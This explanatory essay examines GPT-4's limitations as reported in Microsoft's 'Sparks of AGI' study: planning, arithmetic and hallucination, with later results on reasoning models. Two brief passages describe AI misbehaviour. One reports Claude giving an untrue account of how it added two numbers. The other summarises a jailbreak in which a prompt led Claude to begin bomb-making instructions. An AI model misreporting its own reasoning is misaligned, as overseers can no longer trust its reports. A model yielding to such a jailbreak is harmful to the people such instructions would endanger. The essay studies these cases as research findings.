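# The limitations and societal risks of GPT-4 in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

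## The study, its authors and the model they tested

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of human writing that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released it in March 2023. That same month, fourteen researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published a 155-page study of an earlier version that the public never used. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) argued that this version could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's.

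That claim took most of the attention, but the authors also reported many failures. GPT-4 made mistakes in simple arithmetic, made up facts and could not plan an answer before writing it. They attributed these failures partly to the way the model produces text, and towards the end of the paper they discussed misinformation, bias and jobs. How far these findings can be trusted depends on which model the authors had, how they tested it and what stake their employer had in the result.

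### What the authors claimed

AGI has no settled definition, so the authors had to pick one. According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), they meant systems with broad capabilities of intelligence, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above the human level. GPT-4 planned badly and kept nothing from one conversation to the next. The authors were therefore conceding real weaknesses in two of these three abilities when they called it "incomplete".

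The technology news site The Decoder quotes the paper's authors as denying that GPT-4 was perfect, that it came close to doing everything a human can do, or that it had motives and goals of its own. They called its patterns of intelligence "decidedly not human-like". As an example, the lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that the model could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems but get the sum of two numbers wrong. He accepted the interviewer's suggestion that GPT-4 was AGI in lower case, and gave its lack of memory as one reason.

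Given these qualifications, the paper's claim is roughly that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than earlier models, which is how The Decoder read it. The title suggests a stronger claim. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told the New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe the system's behaviour and chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. Khaleej Times also ran the story, under the headline *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*.

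### Yin Tat Lee and the other authors

Several of the fourteen authors came to language models from mathematics and theory. Bubeck led the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research, and Ronen Eldan is a mathematician. Yin Tat Lee, a different person from Peter Lee, is known for his work in convex optimization, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. He joined the University of Washington's computer science school in 2017 (Allen School, 2020). By then he had shared two best-paper awards, one for a fast approximate solution to the maximum flow problem (how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity) and another for a quicker method of convex optimization. Microsoft's staff profile, *Yin Tat Lee*, lists him as a Principal Researcher.

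In June 2023 Lee, Bubeck, Eldan, Yuanzhi Li and Yi Zhang, who all co-wrote the GPT-4 study, published the first paper on Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models, with other researchers. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, trained in four days on eight chips. The model solved 50.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, at the first attempt. Lee also co-wrote *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) and lists the later Phi models and GPT-5 among his work.

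He has since joined OpenAI while remaining an associate professor at Washington. Bubeck and Eldan also moved to OpenAI, and all three co-wrote *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which reported four new mathematical results obtained with that later model. In March 2023 Bubeck had said that proving new theorems was a clear frontier that GPT-4 was not crossing. By October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* had announced much larger results, including that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, is false.

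"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" is a joint work, and nothing in the public record ties a particular passage to Yin Tat Lee, so its judgements are best read as the group's. Bubeck, Eldan, Kamar and Peter Lee gave the interviews. No separate statement by Yin Tat Lee about GPT-4's limitations or societal risks has turned up, although he later co-wrote a paper on arithmetic in models of this type.

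### The version they tested

The radio journalist David Kestenbaum described the tests in This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*. In September 2022, Peter Lee and others watched a demonstration of a secret new model at Microsoft's headquarters. Lee was sceptical beforehand, and a little worried about how much money his company was putting into the technology. A limited number of employees got access after signing secrecy agreements. Because they couldn't discuss the model with anyone else, a small group of them met in a conference room every Friday to compare what they had seen.

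Their version handled only text, or "text in text out", as co-author Ece Kamar put it. It also lacked the tuning that OpenAI later applied to steer the model away from hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that the company spent about six months making GPT-4 safer and easier to use after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text. That work included collecting people's feedback on the model's answers.

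The public GPT-4 was in practice a different model from the one the study tested. Microsoft described the public version as less powerful than the one its researchers had used, and OpenAI had worked to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts. Seeing one of the study's failures in either version therefore doesn't show how common it was in the other. The comparison has become even harder because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 and from its interface for developers in October 2026.

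### How GPT-4 produces a sentence

Next-word prediction means training a model to predict the next piece of a text, called a token, from everything before it. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may take two or three. The model's context is the text it predicts from, which is the user's prompt and its own output so far.

If a text consists of the tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, the model gives the whole text the probability

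$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the product of its guesses at each position. In training, each guess incurs a penalty of $-\log P$ for the token that really came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half pays 0.69; a model that gave it one per cent pays 4.6. The training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the penalty falls, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

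To write something new, the model runs the same guess in a loop. Kestenbaum's example was the phone keyboard that offers "late" after "Sorry, I'm gonna be home". Continued for two more steps, with invented probabilities and each word treated as a single token, it looks like this:

| Context | Likely next tokens | Token written |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry, I'm gonna be home | late 70%, soon 15%, early 5% | late |
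| Sorry, I'm gonna be home late | tonight 45%, full stop 30%, because 10% | tonight |
| Sorry, I'm gonna be home late tonight | full stop 80%, because 5% | full stop |

This is autoregressive generation. The model produces one token at a time, choosing each based on all the earlier ones, and cannot go back to change them. If it has written "late" but the speaker is going to be early, it has to build the rest of the sentence around the wrong word.

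Bubeck offered an explanation for how a training procedure that never refers to reasoning, eggs or unicorns could produce a model that can deal with them. He suggested that the training text was so large and varied that intelligence was the only structure that could tie it all together. He called this a reasonable hypothesis and expected researchers to spend years testing it. In support, he described a much smaller experiment from his group. A network trained only on systems of linear equations with three variables failed when given four or five. A second network, trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia, handled the larger systems as well. If variety in the data matters that much, any explanation of what GPT-4 could do must centre on the make-up of its training data, which OpenAI has kept secret.

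### New questions in place of benchmarks

Machine learning researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with agreed answers. Bubeck gave two reasons for setting them aside. First, GPT-4 might have been trained on them, so a good score could reflect memorization. As evidence, he cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests in which Google had planted a hidden code so that anyone could check whether a model had trained on it. He said GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Second, he said the benchmarks had become too easy.

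Exams written for people had a different defect. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck thought a headline about hiring it would mislead. GPT-4 would not remember today's work tomorrow, and interviewers never check for this because every human candidate will remember.

The group therefore made up tasks that it believed nobody had written down before. One asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT, running on an older model, suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and resting the laptop on top of them. Another task was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents, and GPT-4 wrote code for a crude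 but recognisable animal. Kamar suspected that the model had memorised a unicorn from somewhere. The researchers then deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way and asked a fresh session to add a horn, which it placed on the head.

The horn test is better evidence than the drawing, because a memorised picture would have been little help with code the researchers had just altered. Some of the other tasks were less original than the method required. Peter Lee's favourite, in which one man moves a cat while another is out of the room, is a variant of a puzzle psychologists have long given to children. Another task, a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, gave a new form to one of the most frequently reprinted proofs in mathematics.

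A striking answer to a single question also does not show how often the model succeeds. Kamar herself said that the behaviours were "not always consistent". Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in the New York Times story that the authors conceded in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal, and might not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation.

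### Secret training data and Microsoft's stake

The day after the study appeared, Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models, called it a press release masquerading as science. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training set, so he thought nobody could seriously test the claim that the model had attained a form of general intelligence. He also cited Ernie Davis's point that OpenAI had started adding users' experiments to its training data, so a question might be new to the model only the first time someone asked it.

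Marcus and Bubeck both held that a test means little if the model may have trained on the answers. Bubeck's remedy was to invent questions, and he was confident that nobody would have put a TikZ unicorn online. Marcus's reply, in effect, is that outsiders have to take such confidence on trust. He has the stronger argument about the word "general", because generality depends on how far a model's ability extends beyond its training, and outsiders can't measure that without knowing the training data. Experiments like the one with the horn reduce the doubt but don't remove it. When some of the same researchers built their own model, phi-1, they could be more open. Gunasekar and colleagues reported the kinds and amounts of text used to train it, about six billion tokens selected from the web and one billion generated with GPT-3.5. They also went back to standard benchmarks to measure it.

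The second complaint concerned Microsoft's financial interest. The company had put $13 billion into OpenAI and employed every author. Sap saw large companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign told Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper showed some interesting phenomena but also made "some really over-the-top claims", which could lead people to trust deeply flawed systems. By their own accounts, given after the study was released, Peter Lee and Eldan had both begun as sceptics. Eldan said he had expected to show that GPT-4 merely sounded as if it understood.

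Both objections cast much more doubt on GPT-4's successes than on its failures. Leaked test questions can make a model look more capable than it is, but they can hardly explain a wrong answer, and a failure is more notable if GPT-4 had seen the problem in training. Microsoft had a commercial reason to play down the weaknesses, so its researchers are fairly credible when they report them. Marcus accepted this part of the study, citing the researchers' admission that planning on complex tasks remained unsolved.

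The failures are also limited as evidence. Outsiders could not rerun either the failures or the successes on the early model, and an informal search for errors does not establish how often they occur. A wrong answer to one prompt may be poor evidence of what a model can do with another. In an example from the 2025 paper on GPT-5, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, and the model wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. In a new session, he first posed an easier version of the problem, then repeated the original question word for word and got the correct answer.

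Marcus's objection applies more strongly to the paper's explanation of GPT-4's errors than to the errors themselves. Anyone with access to the model could observe that it got a sum wrong. But the explanation that it did so because it writes one token at a time is a claim about the model's workings, and the errors might equally have come from gaps in the training data or from a design feature that OpenAI had not disclosed.

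## Planning failures and the call to go beyond next-word prediction

Planning here means choosing an early step based on what a later step will require. Bubeck's group found GPT-4 poor at this and blamed autoregressive generation, which seems to give a model no chance to plan. If that explanation is right, more data and a bigger network would not fix the problem. The study's abstract therefore raised the "possible need for pursuing a new paradigm that moves beyond next-word prediction".

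### Three puzzles that need a look ahead

In one of the group's tests, GPT-4 had to change a single number on the left side of the equation $7\times4+8\times8=92$ so that the total became 106. It confidently gave a wrong answer. Cal Newport, who writes about technology, described the test in 2024, based on a talk Bubeck had given at MIT.

Changing one number on the left side of $7 \times 4 + 8 \times 8 = 92$ to make the total 106 means adding 14. Raising the 4 by one adds 7, raising the 7 by one adds 4, and raising either 8 by one adds 8. Since 14 is a multiple of 7 but not of 4 or 8, the 4 must become a 6, giving $42 + 64 = 106$. A solver has to work out how each possible change affects the total before choosing one, but a model that answers immediately chooses before doing that work.

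The researchers also asked GPT-4 for a poem that made sense and whose last line was the first line with its words in reverse order. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which made success impossible because the poem then had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I." "Night follows day" would have worked, because "Day follows night" is also a sentence, but a poet only picks such a line with the ending in mind. This is weaker evidence of a failure to plan than the sum. GPT-4 may have missed that the reversed line had to be grammatical, and we can't tell from one wrong answer whether it failed to plan or misread the instruction.

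The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so three disks need seven. It starts by moving the smallest disk to the target peg if there are three disks, and to the spare peg if there are four. The reason only becomes clear several moves later, when the largest disk needs an empty peg. Newport credits other researchers with finding that GPT-4 struggled with this puzzle and had similar trouble with stacking blocks and scheduling shipments. A player can undo a bad move in Hanoi by making extra moves, which isn't possible with a line of verse.

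### From one token at a time to no plan

The argument that connects these failures to next-word prediction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model commits to its answer one token at a time.
2. It cannot revise a token that it has written.
3. In some tasks the right early token depends on what has to come later.
4. The model will therefore fail at those tasks.

In his interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck described a further problem using a longer sum, three times seven plus 21 times 27, in which GPT-4 could change one digit to reach a new total. It picked a digit more or less at random. The wrong choice then entered its context and "becomes part of its truth", he said, so the model kept making mistakes to justify it. He considered this and the lack of planning very serious limitations, above all for mathematics.

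Later evidence from another model supports his view that the text a model has already written pushes it to continue in the same direction. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a prompt that tricked the company's model Claude into starting to give bomb-making instructions. Internal signals that favour correct grammar and consistency kept the answer going, and Claude refused only after finishing a grammatical sentence.

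The argument about planning has a gap, though. Its conclusion follows only if the model has worked out nothing about the later tokens when it writes the early one, and none of the premises establishes that. A model that writes tokens in order can still work out something about later ones in advance. The formula for next-word prediction is an identity that holds for any collection of texts, including one made up entirely of poems whose last lines sensibly reverse their first lines. A perfect predictor of those poems would choose a reversible opening every time, even while writing one token after another. A real model's failure must therefore come from how much it can compute before each token and what it has learned to compute.

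Newport took the opposite view. He argued that such models could never truly plan, however large they became, because their architecture is static and feedforward, with information passing once through a fixed stack of layers. He held that simulating the future requires repetition and the exploration of new possibilities, which he expected to come from separate planning programs joined to a language model. A reader replied beneath his post that only producing a single token is feedforward. Each token is fed back as input for the next, and this loop lets a chatbot write a plan and then follow it. The reader added that a developer could give the model functions for storing notes or for deleting its latest tokens and trying again.

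The reader was right about the loop, and it disproves Newport's "never". The narrower claim that GPT-4 could not do any planning without writing it down still stands. This claim fits the puzzles, which all called for an immediate answer, and Bubeck's remark that GPT-4 added more accurately when told to print each step. It also attributes the failures to answering at once rather than to the architecture. However, a user who supplies all the steps has done the planning for the model.

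### A rhyme chosen before the line

Even the narrower claim was too strict for a later model. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model supplied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that internal signals for "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

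Finding a signal does not show that the model uses it, so the researchers altered the signal. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme. They repeated the insertion on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model's line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the change had an effect only at the line break, where a plan for the next line would have to be.

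Changing the plan changed the line, so the experiment is good evidence that a model trained to output one token at a time can choose an end point in advance and write towards it. However, the researchers detected planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The plan also covered a single line, while the reversed poem requires one that spans the whole text. A result about Claude does not establish what GPT-4 was doing, but it does refute the general inference that a model writing token by token has no foresight. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" relied on that inference in its explanation.

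### Blocks World in 2023

Three puzzles can illustrate a weakness, but they are too few to measure it. To measure such weaknesses, researchers in automated planning have long used Blocks World, in which a program must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving one uncovered block at a time. The order of moves matters because putting block A on block B may first require clearing whatever stands on each of them. A simple program can check whether a proposed plan works.

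Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, reported in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of his Blocks World problems, more than GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 had. His team then disguised the problems by changing the names of the actions and objects. The logic stayed the same, and ordinary planning software could still solve them, but GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply. Kambhampati concluded that GPT-4 was retrieving approximate matches from its training text rather than searching for plans.

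This diagnosis differs from Bubeck's. Disguising the names doesn't change the order in which GPT-4 writes, so autoregressive generation alone cannot explain why it hurt performance so much. At least part of GPT-4's trouble with planning seems to have come from how it had learned to represent a problem.

### Reasoning models and the Towers of Hanoi

From 2024 onwards, the leading laboratories trained reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. They learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A reasoning model can try one number in the sum, check the total, and try another number if the total is wrong before giving an answer.

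In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave several reasoning models four puzzles, including Blocks World and the Towers of Hanoi, and steadily increased the size of each puzzle. They also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without the reasoning step. The step brought little or no benefit on small puzzles and helped on medium ones, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left.

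In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus considered the result devastating. Claude solved the puzzle with seven disks less than 80% of the time and almost never with eight, though Marcus thought a bright and patient seven-year-old could master it. Mirzadeh told him that the models did no better when they were given the solution method and only had to follow it. Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers to do such tasks more reliably than they can.

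*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes what the Tower of Hanoi puzzle measured, pointing out that it needs many moves but almost no thought for each one. It also reports a preliminary test in which the same generation of models had to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the written-out solution has 32,767 moves. A correct program shows that a model has the method, but not that it can carry out the method move by move, which is what the Apple team had tested.

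Could the collapse be an accumulation of small slips? Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability $p$. It then solves $n$ disks with probability

$$p^{\,2^n-1}.$$

A constant error rate per move is not enough to explain why Claude solved seven disks nearly 80% of the time but hardly ever solved eight. Eight disks take 255 moves, about twice the 127 for seven, so with a constant error rate, the success rate for eight should be roughly the square of the rate for seven, or about 60%.

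Some critics suspected that the models stopped early because the full answer would be too long to write. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to fail at four. They made mostly legal moves but went back and forth without finishing, which looks much more like the lack of foresight that Bubeck described than a limit on output length.

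The same researchers found a clear error in another of Apple's puzzles, where pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs, but the Apple team had counted failures on these impossible cases. Gemini solved solvable versions with as many as 100 pairs. The Hanoi result is more reliable than the river result, but it describes models from the first half of 2025.

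### Blocks World after GPT-4

Later models have overturned the Blocks World result. PlanBench, a set of planning tests from Kambhampati's group, includes a version of Blocks World with disguised names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% across four PlanBench datasets, including this one, without an outside planning system. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with the planning system that the researchers built around it, so planning ability still varies between models.

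PlanBench problems are small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated new tasks with up to 477 blocks, some of which need more than 1,000 steps. They allowed the models no tools and checked every plan with a validation program. The number of Blocks World tasks solved, out of 45, was as follows:

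| Solver | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 29 | 29 |

Across all eight kinds of task, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 and Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner, solved 234. Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks when names were disguised. The models also produced long plans without errors, including a valid 1,729-step plan from GPT-5. These results largely refute Kambhampati's claim that language models can only retrieve, at least for the best models.

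Two details weaken the Blocks World scores as evidence of foresight. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised puzzle from its structure, so memory of similar problems may have helped, though it lost only seven tasks in all across the four kinds it did not recognise. It also tended to put every block on the table and build the target stacks from scratch, a safe method that requires little looking ahead. The test accepted any valid plan. Corrêa and his co-authors say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, and these planners often need only seconds on a single processor, while the language models run on large clusters of chips.

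### Whether a new paradigm was needed

Bubeck was more specific than the abstract about what should change. In March 2023, he said that next-word prediction might have no limit as a training method, because it had produced intelligence in the first place. But he thought it was very limiting "at least at generation time", when a system should be able to plan and revisit its mistakes, and he expected this to require a slightly different system.

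Reasoning models generate text by the same loop as GPT-4, but their training has moved beyond next-word prediction by adding rewards for results. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 mainly to this kind of training. The inability to revise a token matters less than it seemed to in 2023, since a model can write that an attempt has failed and start again before it gives its answer. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" was right that GPT-4's way of answering was a handicap and that next-word prediction alone would not remove it. But it was too pessimistic about autoregressive generation, which proved compatible with much better planning.

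The remedy takes more computation, and the model still has to pick out the current state of a problem from everything it has written so far. Some researchers are therefore trying other formats. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), a language model solves the Towers of Hanoi with an editable stack of instructions. It replaces "move three disks" with three smaller instructions, then expands one of those, and outputs its first move only when it reaches an instruction for a single disk. At each step, the prompt contains only the current instruction. The plan thus exists before the first move, as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* called for, although the model still writes every piece of it as tokens.

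Besides better planning, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" called for long-term memory, continual learning and calibrated confidence, meaning that a model's certainty should match how often it is right. Bubeck considered memory and learning the most important, and said he would consider GPT-4 AGI in capital letters if it had both. He also wanted to connect models to simulators during training so that they could run experiments and generate their own data. Longer reasoning before an answer helps with none of this, because the model loses what it works out in one session unless some other mechanism stores it.

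### New mathematics as the marker

Bubeck regarded proving new theorems as an unambiguous test of whether a model could produce new knowledge. He thought it plausible that models would pass it, and he imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. But he questioned whether such a proof would be what people had wanted if no human could understand the concepts in it.

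In the Simons Institute's *Debate* (December 2024), he argued for the motion that scaling language models in the current way would be enough to generate the new proof techniques needed for major open conjectures. Tom McCoy of Yale, known for the paper "Embers of Autoregression", argued against it.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

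The proof therefore meets Bubeck's marker in nearly the form he described. Its implications for planning are less direct. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance, so some of the long-range direction came from Alpöge. The newsletter contrasts this with OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence that a model can work through a long argument without guidance. Neither the proof nor these results settle the debate with McCoy, because the motion was about scaling, and the newer models differ from those of 2024 in training as well as size.

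The difficulty that Bubeck foresaw has also occurred. Alpöge published no version for human readers. His attempts at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

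## Arithmetic errors and hallucination

Bubeck's group also blamed answering at once for GPT-4's mistakes in arithmetic. One of its problems was $116\times114+178\times157$, which takes three steps on paper:

$$116\times114=13{,}224,\qquad 178\times157=27{,}946,\qquad 13{,}224+27{,}946=41{,}170.$$

A model that gives only the total has to produce the first digit, 4, before it has written either product. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write down the intermediate steps first, its accuracy on problems of this form rose to 100% for numbers from 1 to 40 and to 90% for numbers from 1 to 200.

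When GPT-4 wrote down the steps, it could read each product back from its context. This suggests it could produce the right method, and that much of its trouble came from carrying it out without writing down the intermediate results. Writing out the steps did not eliminate errors on problems with larger numbers, perhaps because multiplying 178 by 157 also takes several steps that the model did not write down. An error in that product carries into the total, and GPT-4 tended to justify its mistakes once it had written them.

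### Multiplication with the digits reversed

In November 2023, Ruoqi Shen of the University of Washington and five of the study's authors, including Yin Tat Lee, published a closer look at the problem in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023). They asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of numbers without requesting any steps. It got 59% of the products right when both numbers had three digits, 5% when both had four and 0% when both had five. When one of the numbers had a single digit, it was right at least 96% of the time.

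The researchers then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, to multiply. It had about 100 million parameters and learned from 300,000 examples, with each digit as its own token. They tried four ways of writing the same problem, with a hash sign in place of the equals sign. The table shows the accuracy of each format when the model was trained on numbers of up to five digits.

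| Format | $73866\times1001$ as the model sees it | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 73866 × 1001 # 73939866 | 67% | 8% | 1% |
| Padded with zeros | 73866 × 01001 # 0073939866 | 86% | 73% | 59% |
| Product reversed | 73866 × 1001 # 66893937 | 100% | 28% | 2% |
| Padded and reversed | 73866 × 01001 # 6689393700 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Padding gives all numbers the same length, so the units, tens and hundreds are always in the same positions. Without it, the model first has to find the multiplication sign and count from there.

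Reversal helps because of carrying. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, as $a_0, a_1, \dots$ and $b_0, b_1, \dots$. Column $k$ of the product then adds up to

$$s_k=c_k+\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j,$$

where $c_k$ is the carry from the column before. The last digit of $s_k$ goes into the product and the rest carries over. In $73866\times1001$ the only carry arises in the fifth column from the right, where $7+6=13$. It turns the 8 in the next column into a 9. Someone writing 73,939,866 from left to right reaches that 9 before the column that produces the carry, and so has to foresee it. In the reversed product the fifth column comes first. The model still has to work out the carry, which it never writes down, but it can do so from columns it has already finished.

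With both changes and training on numbers of up to 15 digits, the small model multiplied numbers of up to 12 digits almost perfectly and got 84% of the 15-by-15-digit products right. When the researchers extended the range to 20 digits, they called the results for larger numbers unsatisfactory, though they had not tuned the training.

These results support Bubeck's explanation in one respect. With padding, reversing the product raised accuracy on five-digit factors from 59% to 100%, so the order in which a model must commit to its digits matters. Order was not the only obstacle, though, since reversal without padding achieved only 2%. The successful model still wrote one token at a time, without revising or showing its working, so GPT-4's failure on five-digit products doesn't prove that autoregressive generation rules them out.

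The remedy is narrow, however. The small model did nothing but multiply, and a chatbot's users want products the usual way round.

### Common tasks and rare ones

Another explanation for GPT-4's errors is based on its training text. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of tasks that are equally hard for a person but not equally common online. GPT-4 did reasonably well at applying $\tfrac{9}{5}x+32$, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and poorly at $\tfrac{7}{5}x+31$, which has no particular use. Both take one multiplication and one addition, so autoregressive generation alone can't explain the gap, just as it couldn't with the disguised Blocks World problems.

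They found the same pattern with ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three most common shifts online (1, 3 and 13), and under 3% for any other shift. With a shift of 13, it also decoded 51% of messages that were likely English sentences, but only 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. In one answer, it wrote that some names "were changed" when the message said they "were chanted".

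McCoy and his co-authors explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

Only one output is correct for a given sum or cipher, so the first factor on the right should be zero for every other output, which would make the second factor irrelevant. But a model's estimate of the first factor is never exact. It gives wrong outputs a little probability, so a familiar wrong output can score higher than an unfamiliar right one. Errors are more likely on rare tasks because the model has had less practice at estimating that factor. The probability of the input mattered little in most of the tasks, but it did matter for birthdays, which nobody can work out from a name.

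McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4 study discussed how next-word prediction affects planning, but they complain that researchers had neglected those effects when designing tests. They also concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely outputs, so their argument does not depend on the order in which a system writes. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's scores on the ciphers, but common shifts and likely messages remained easier.

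Frequency in the training data cannot fully explain the errors either. In the multiplication experiment, accuracy on five-digit factors ranged from 1% to 100% across the four formats, even though each format had the same number of training examples. For GPT-4 itself, the effects of frequency and difficulty are hard to separate, because long products are both rarer in print and harder to compute in one go.

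A computer can do the calculations for GPT-4. *GPT-4 Equipped with Numeric Calculation* (2023), a Microsoft technical report, called the model "weak at calculating with numbers" and had it write code to do them.

### How Claude adds two numbers

Unlike the two experiments above, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked inside a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it did a sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they report that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used a memorised table to establish that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

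The model thus avoided the problem of carrying, at least for two-digit numbers, by estimating the size of the answer while it computed the last digit. It had also learned something more general than a list of sums. The internal signal for "6 plus 9" was active when the model predicted a journal volume's year from its number. When the researchers replaced that signal with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

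When asked how it got 95, Claude answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers had observed a different one. An explanation given after the answer is therefore poor evidence of how a model calculated. However, a model can use steps that come before its answer, as GPT-4's gains show. The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

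### Invented details and the wrong airport gate

Hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. In his interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck distinguished two kinds. An in-context hallucination is a statement that the supplied text does not support, such as an invented detail in a summary. An open-world hallucination is a false statement about the world that nobody can check against the supplied text. For example, the group asked GPT-4 where to find the McDonald's at Sea-Tac, Seattle's airport. It answered gate C2, but the correct answer was B3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that other researchers make a similar distinction between faithfulness and factuality errors.

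Bubeck saw no real difference between a hallucination and a factual error, and he applied the same view to arithmetic. GPT-4 often skipped a step in a calculation. He called this a kind of "hallucination by omission" because the model had in effect made up the claim that the step was unnecessary.

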